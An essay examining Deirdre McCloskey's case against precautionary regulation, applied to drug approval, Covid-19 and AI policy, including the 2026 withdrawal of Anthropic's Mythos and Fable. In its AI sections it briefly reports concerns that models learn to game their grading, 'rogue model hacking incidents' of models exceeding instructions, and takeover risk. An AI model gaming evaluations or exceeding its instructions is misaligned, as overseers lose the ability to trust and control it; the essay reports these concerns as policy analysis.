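McCloskey lists Sunstein among the "statist" thinkers she opposes, yet he makes the best argument for her side. Sunstein says the strong precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who must avoid any chance of harm can neither approve a new drug, because it might poison people, nor reject it, because people might die without it.

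David Henderson (Econlib, 2017) gives the example of misoprostol, which prevents stomach ulcers caused by aspirin and similar painkillers. The FDA approved it in December 1988, but patients in some other countries could get it as early as 1985. Delays like this are easy to overlook because patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it existed, while newspapers report on the victims when a regulator approves a dangerous one.

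The opposite error, allowing a dangerous drug to be sold, is just as real. Even FEE's *Economists Against the FDA* (2000) begins with two disasters. Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, mostly children, in 1937, and thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took in Europe from 1957, deformed 10,000 babies. Congress responded to the first by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe, and to the second by passing the 1962 amendments, which also required them to prove that new drugs worked. But Americans had largely escaped thalidomide under the older law, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied that it was safe.

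The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) tried to measure the effects of the 1962 amendments. Using earlier trends, he predicted that the number of new drugs introduced each year would have changed little without the amendments. Instead, it fell from more than 40 to about 16. He also looked at whether sales of new drugs held up as doctors gained experience with them, and concluded that useless drugs had been a small problem before 1962. By his estimate, patients had therefore lost much more from missing good drugs than they had saved by avoiding bad ones.

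Peltzman's critics replied that the fall in new drugs began before 1962 and also happened in other countries, perhaps because chemists had already found the drugs that were easiest to discover. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) tested this by comparing the United States with Britain. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore had other causes, but regulation is still a likely reason the American decline was larger.

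The 1962 law also led to a review of medicines already on the market, which provides better evidence on useless drugs. By 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, which was 31 percent of products but perhaps a smaller share of sales. Peltzman probably underestimated what the law saved patients, but he was right that delay also harms them. His study supports faster approval and less demanding proof of effectiveness. It only weakly supports McCloskey's case for private certifiers, because the FDA was already checking safety before 1962.

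### When one failure ends the trials

Trial and error works when people survive their errors. Nassim Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors argued in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that it fails where an error could bring ruin, an irreversible loss too large for any later trial to make up. They would reserve strong precaution for dangers that could spread through a whole system, such as the global environment. Read says in a later paper, *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, that this limited version escapes the usual criticisms.

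A society that takes a 1 percent risk of ruin 100 times has a 37 percent chance of surviving (0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Chance of ruin per trial | Chance of surviving 100 trials | Chance of surviving 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

Larger rewards do not change these odds. If each success raises income by 5 percent, a society that survives 100 trials at the highest risk will be about 131 times richer. Averaged over all societies, including those that fail, income still rises 48-fold, so the gamble would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet 63 out of 100 such societies would end with nothing. McCloskey wants cost-benefit tests for state policies, but a test based on averages can badly mislead when ruin is possible.

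The argument depends on the risk staying the same. If people learn from near misses and halve the danger each time, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent and so on, the chance of surviving every trial is about 98 percent. Sunstein's point also still holds when ruin is possible, because avoiding a technology can be dangerous too. A society might face a 0.2 percent yearly chance of destruction by natural plagues, and a new technology might halve that chance but carry a single 1 percent risk of ruin. The society would then have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century with the technology and an 82 percent chance without it.

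The hardest step is deciding which risks could be ruinous. Taleb and his co-authors count genetically modified crops among them, although major scientific reviews have found that the approved ones are as safe to eat as conventional crops. McCloskey could fairly call this another hobgoblin. But two centuries of successful innovation cannot show that ruin is impossible, because only a society that had escaped ruin could have such a record.

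Her case for trial and error is strongest when harm is limited, visible, reversible and can be charged to whoever caused it. A bad restaurant meets all four conditions, but chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, met none. Chemists introduced them around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous coolants. Two scientists first warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful sunlight. The damage was global, nobody could trace one person's skin cancer to one manufacturer, and the ozone layer will not recover until about the middle of this century. In 1987, while some of the science was still unsettled, governments agreed to cut production, and companies then developed substitutes. A ban can leave plenty of room for innovation if it covers a specific danger.

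### Covid-19 as a test

On pandemics, McCloskey is more favourable to state action than her general attack on regulation suggests. In May 2020 she predicted on her website that business would insure against future plagues better than government could, but she was discussing limits on foreign suppliers, not quarantine. In November 2020 she condemned people who refused masks and said that liberalism allows "reasonable compulsion in national emergencies". By 2024 she was calling school closures and the damage to city centres "coercive overreach", though she still thought the state could justly act against something like the Black Death.

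Her prediction about insurance has held up only moderately well. The Wimbledon tournament had bought pandemic cover for years and collected more than £100 million when it cancelled in 2020. Most businesses had no such cover, and many policies excluded viruses. An insurer can pay for one burnt factory with the premiums from a thousand others, but a pandemic closes all of them at once. Insurance also pays for losses but does not prevent infection.

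Covid-19 fails her four conditions almost completely. People could spread it before they felt ill, victims rarely knew who had infected them, and the dead could not be compensated. The harm was not limited either. If each case infects 2.5 others, a single case leads to about 9,500 new ones in the tenth round of infection, compared with about nine if precautions halve the rate of spread, so waiting for certainty before acting meant many more infections.

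McCloskey counts the risk from an unmasked stranger as harm, so her harm limit already permits some precaution. But she does not say how dangerous a disease must be before compulsion becomes reasonable, or who decides that the emergency is over.

The missing threshold matters most for schools. In July 2026 she told Mounk that America had closed them because "the old teachers were afraid" of catching Covid from children, which she called appalling. She said Sweden was virtually the only country that kept its schools open. That is roughly right for younger pupils, but Sweden moved those over 16 to remote teaching in spring 2020. Jonas Vlachos and colleagues (2021) found that teachers in the open schools were about twice as likely to catch the virus as those teaching remotely. The teachers' fear was therefore reasonable, at least before vaccines.

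McCloskey has a better case against the long school closures that followed. Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that local party loyalties and the strength of teachers' unions explained American reopening decisions in autumn 2020 better than the severity of the local outbreak. This fits her warning that organised groups capture rules made for the public. Closing schools for a few weeks in March 2020 was a defensible precaution because little was known about the virus, but keeping them closed for a year needed much stronger evidence, which many school boards did not have.

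### Whose ignorance?

McCloskey's humility about what people can know is a reason to doubt regulators before innovators. Regulators cannot foresee what an invention will become, and their mistakes affect everyone at once. An innovator's mistake usually ruins only the innovator and a few investors, while rivals try something else.

But innovators are ignorant too. The chemists who introduced chlorofluorocarbons knew far more about refrigeration than any official, yet they had no idea what the gases would do to the ozone layer. When a product can harm people who never agreed to use it, its maker decides for them with limited knowledge, much as a central planner does. Humility about what anyone can know is therefore a reason to doubt both planners and innovators, and to favour small trials that people can stop.

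Drug testing already works this way. A company gives a new medicine to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds, then to thousands, and stops if too many fall ill. The regulator who requires these stages needs to know only that early mistakes should be small, not which drug will succeed. This takes much less knowledge than choosing the industries of the future, so McCloskey's argument against industrial policy is a weak objection to staged testing.

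## What she says about AI and what her arguments imply for regulating it

McCloskey appears to have devoted only two short pieces to AI, a column in July 2023 and a magazine item in May 2024. In both she argues that AI is less new than people think and warns against regulating it. She doesn't mention a particular law in either, so readers have to infer her views on AI licensing or chip controls from her other work.

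### Her two pieces on AI

More than 350 technology executives, researchers and academics signed a statement in May 2023 warning that AI could cause human extinction (Morozov 2023, *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*). They said that reducing this danger should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. In *The AI Panic is Insane*, McCloskey (2023) replied that America was panicking. Congress might regulate, she wrote, "which is always a worrying sign of a panic attack". Her opening words, "Maybe not in Brazil", suggest she wrote the piece for her weekly column in *Folha de S.Paulo*.

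McCloskey defines AI as a computer's ability to do things that people associate with intelligent beings, and argues that people have always built such abilities into their tools. A bow does part of the aiming that a spear-thrower must do himself. Punched cards set the pattern on early automatic looms, so the weaver no longer had to think about each thread. She quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances as people learn to do a greater number of important things without thinking about them. She calls language "probably the most dangerous artificial intelligence machine ever", because technology leaders can use it to terrify everyone. She takes it as obvious that the state should not regulate language.

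Her second piece, "AI Is Nothing New", appeared in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), a symposium in the libertarian magazine Reason with short essays by David Brin, Robin Hanson, Mike Godwin and others. She takes a dictionary-style definition of AI and removes the word "computer". She says the remaining words describe a phrase book, which also translates between languages, if clumsily. She grants that a computer that can turn spoken English into Mandarin is "pretty cool, and pretty new". Her darker example is face recognition that lets the Chinese Communist Party follow every citizen day and night.

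That example matters because the wrongdoer is a government. At Boise State in 2026, McCloskey said she wished people were less frightened of Amazon and more frightened of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Her principles therefore give her a strong reason to support restricting police use of face recognition, even though that would mean regulating AI.

She also uses "technology" very broadly. In a September 2023 column, *New Technology Caused by Liberalism Made the Moden World*, she counts reinforced concrete, the modern university and votes for women as new ways of doing things that made people rich. A definition this broad easily covers AI too.

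She does not seem to have written about AI at any length since. Neither AI nor technology appears in any of the 23 chapter titles of her *Equality of Permission*. She did not discuss AI at Boise State, though she told students there that "great technological unemployment" was a myth.

### Bows, cars and bombs

People have long handed mental work to tools, but governments regulate most of the things McCloskey compares AI to. Courts punish fraud, threats and defamation, which people commit with language. Drivers need licences, and cars must pass crash tests. Only states own atomic bombs, and international inspectors monitor how fuel is used in civilian reactors.

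Atomic bombs are the most awkward case for her. She concedes that arrows and cars "can get out of hand, and make us go extinct", and says the same is true of many novelties, including the atomic bombs that the signatories had in mind. The comparison is meant to make AI look ordinary, but nobody could wipe out humanity with arrows, and governments did not rely on customers and lawsuits to control the bomb. McCloskey could reply that a government built the bomb and that only a government has ever dropped one on a city. That is a good reason to fear a state monopoly on AI, but not a reason to let anyone build something equally dangerous.

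Her comparison with language has some legal force in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, count as speech, but he recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. Still, the comparison is much stronger for a model that writes an essay than for one that breaks into a hospital's computers.

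McCloskey also assumes that AI will remain a tool, like a bow whose user chooses the target. But companies now use AI models as agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

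One expert's forecast proves little, and the signatories of 2023 also could not calculate the risk. But there is some evidence that models sometimes exceed their instructions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* mentions "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents". These incidents are far less serious than a takeover, but they differ from anything a loom did.

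The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of McCloskey's case in their essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to Prospect, they expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform most fields. One reason is that places such as hospitals must consider safety before adopting it. Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, a reason for reassurance that McCloskey's list of old tools does not provide. But the reassuring forecast then depends partly on caution, and some of that caution comes from rules she might want to repeal.

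*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier inventions. But it also opposes slowing down, arguing that America's adversaries would keep developing weapons while American defences stood still. So McCloskey could be wrong about what AI is and still be right to resist a particular rule.

### Who should steer?

McCloskey's main opponent on the direction of technology is Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically help workers. They want the state to discourage excessive automation and surveillance, and to encourage companies to build tools that make workers more useful.

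*Deirdre McCloskey reviews the book Power and Progress* (2023) excerpts her somewhat scornful review of Acemoglu and Johnson's book. She says they regard citizens as bad or sad children whom experts must manage. She says it "remains a sacred mystery" how Commerce Department officials would know which way to steer innovation or which skills workers will need. She also complains that Acemoglu and Johnson praise the American Progressives of a century ago without mentioning the Progressives' enthusiasm for eugenics, and that they deplore long factory hours without acknowledging that farm labourers also worked long hours.

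McCloskey's charge of treating adults as children fits a ban better than a tax or a grant, which leaves everyone free to choose. Her question about knowledge is harder to answer, because someone would still have to predict which tools will help workers. She concedes that some poor workers "did not benefit in the short run," but writes that even they have gained enormously in the long run. Acemoglu and Johnson are asking about workers such as a weaver who lost his trade at forty, whose grandchildren got most of the long-run gain.

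Acemoglu's 2026 position is milder than the one McCloskey attacked. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a regulator would have to inspect how each company uses AI. Acemoglu said he had never argued for a regulator that permits only "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that helps people do new or more sophisticated work. He would start by changing what technology companies aspire to build and give public policy "a supporting role".

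He told Cowen that he has nothing against automation as such, but he worries that wages suffer when machines take over old tasks faster than new ones appear. In his research with Pascual Restrepo, the wages of manual workers fell where robots took over jobs such as welding and painting. He added that Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers created many new tasks when they brought in robots, while American ones did not. This is useful evidence that the effects of a technology depend on choices. But car companies made the choices in his example, so it supports the case for better management at least as much as the case for steering by the state.

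Acemoglu still wants policy to change. "We need to redirect AI," he told Lichtenberg (2026) in *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*. His proposals in the article include reconsidering how governments tax capital gains and wages, limiting the dominance of the largest technology companies, and giving workers more say.

McCloskey might accept some of this. Suppose a worker costs a firm $50,000 a year before a 15 percent payroll tax, and untaxed software that does the same job costs $55,000. The tax raises the cost of the worker to $57,500, so the firm buys the software even though the worker is cheaper before tax. Taxing both equally would correct this without requiring any official to foresee the future. Her objections about knowledge and lobbying would apply directly to a grant for whatever a ministry considers "pro-worker".

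Acemoglu and McCloskey would disagree more about the size of companies. Acemoglu fears that large language models will concentrate power in a few companies, though he sees a roughly 30 percent chance that competition will prevent this. McCloskey told her students at Boise State that natural monopoly is a minor problem in modern economies. She will probably be right about AI as well if models remain easy to copy, but her reliance on rivals to drive prices down will be much harder to defend if only two or three companies can afford the best models.

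### Applying her arguments to AI policy

Other writers have been quicker than McCloskey to draw conclusions about AI from her work. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* applies her Bourgeois Deal, which it calls the Bourgeois Bargain, to rules meant to prevent harm before it occurs. It argues that a government that interferes with innovators' risk-taking cannot expect the same results from them. It also warns that regulation discourages young inventors, and that nobody will ever see what they would have invented.

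The unseen losses are real, but a good rule also prevents accidents that would otherwise have happened, and that benefit is unseen too. The deal also doesn't cover people harmed by an AI they never bought. The article doesn't specify which AI rules may be necessary, which is what most of the dispute is about.

Her arguments apply very unevenly to the main proposals. The verdicts below are inferences from her general principles, not positions she has announced.

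| Policy | Which of her arguments apply | Probable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for AI companies | Knowledge, forecasting and lobbying | Against |
| Export controls on chips | Freedom to trade, but also her exception for defence | Against as trade policy, open as defence policy |
| Licensing before release | Equal permission, knowledge and lobbying | Against, with possible exceptions for grave dangers |
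| Disclosure duties | Costs that weigh most on small firms | Acceptable if cheap |
| Liability for harm | None against it, since she prefers lawsuits to regulators | In favour |

McCloskey's arguments apply most easily to subsidies for AI. In her 2024 draft, she says that people in a liberal economy are "permitted—not subsidized by extractions from others" to try a new venture. In a 2021 magazine debate, she argued that taxpayers should not fund deep-space exploration, and pointed out that communications satellites had quickly become commercial. By the same reasoning, a profitable data centre doesn't need a subsidy, because investors can build it. The argument applies less easily to AI safety research, because its benefits go largely to people who did not pay for it.

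Export controls on chips stop a willing seller from dealing with a willing buyer, just as tariffs do. But supporters of the controls want to keep powerful AI from a hostile army, and McCloskey accepts that the state must defend the country. Officials would have to judge whether the buyer can get similar chips elsewhere, which is difficult but doesn't require them to pick the next successful product. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, says developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls work only at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, so they are easier to control than published weights, which anyone can copy.

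Her principles conflict with the precautionary principle over licensing. A developer who needs an official's approval before each release no longer has a general permission to try things. In the Reason symposium, Zach Weissmueller compares AI with nuclear power. He says 48 American reactors went from groundbreaking to producing power between 1967 and 1979, while two recent ones in Georgia took almost 17 years and cost more than $28 billion. He blames regulation, though high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also stopped many reactors in the 1970s.

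A licensing law must also say which models need a licence. The simplest test is how much computing power a company used to train a model, which small firms can easily check. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls this a useful screen but a poor measure of risk, since later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. It recommends adding tests for dangerous abilities and giving officials authority to update the criteria. Those changes would track the danger better but give officials more discretion, which McCloskey thinks benefits lobbyists.

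Disclosure duties leave people free to try things, and adults need information to judge for themselves. Godwin's contribution to the symposium illustrates this need with early nineteenth-century medicine, a free market in which patients could rarely tell a good doctor from a quack. But Weissmueller complains that European rules requiring companies to report on copyrighted training data mainly create work for lawyers. McCloskey could consistently support a short public report on what a model can do and oppose a thousand-page one.

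Liability is the form of regulation that best fits her arguments. Weissmueller proposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The largest AI companies could afford much bigger damages than an ordinary manufacturer. Cowen described Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as a trillion-dollar company, so a $10 billion accident might not bankrupt it. But a start-up that publishes its weights and then closes could pay almost nothing, and victims of an attack might never learn which model the attacker had used. A catastrophe on the scale that Christiano fears might also leave no court to hear the case.

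### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The United States tried something close to licensing in 2026, without passing a law. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing, as the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation, points out.

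On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two related Anthropic models, Mythos and the publicly available Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable, but Americans lost access too. The models returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

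Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the June 12 decision apparently followed Amazon's report of a way around the model's safeguards, and that it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a watchdog group, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). By mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

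McCloskey does not seem to have commented on the episode, but she could object to almost every part of it. Companies cannot have equal permissions if the rule is hidden from them. Officials without a published test are relying on the kind of judgement she distrusts. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so nobody outside the government can be sure that safety was the motive. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, had warned that any regulatory choke point would "inevitably become a tool of political power". It preferred voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's AI centre, which Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed since 2024.

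A critic who favors precaution would answer that hospitals and power companies never agreed to bear the risk of a model that is unusually good at breaking into computers. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days. If the two models were worth $100 million a day to their users, it cost $1.9 billion, which was worthwhile if the delay cut the chance of a $200 billion cyberattack by about one percentage point. These figures are invented, but they show that a short delay can be worth its cost. However, a delay reduces risk only if somebody uses it to find and fix a problem, and without a published test, the public cannot tell whether anyone did.

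The critic could therefore agree with much of McCloskey's complaint and still want a stronger law. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, criticises the order for failing to make its framework mandatory. A separate article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made it mandatory without authority from Congress. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override. McCloskey would probably oppose even this, but it answers her objection to secret and arbitrary rule much better than the present system does.

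The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). McCloskey would have reason to welcome that, because people can adapt an open model without asking anyone's permission. But while Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable when the government objected, nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. The precautionary argument for checking a model before release is strongest when a mistake cannot be undone, so it applies most to the open models that the administration has exempted.
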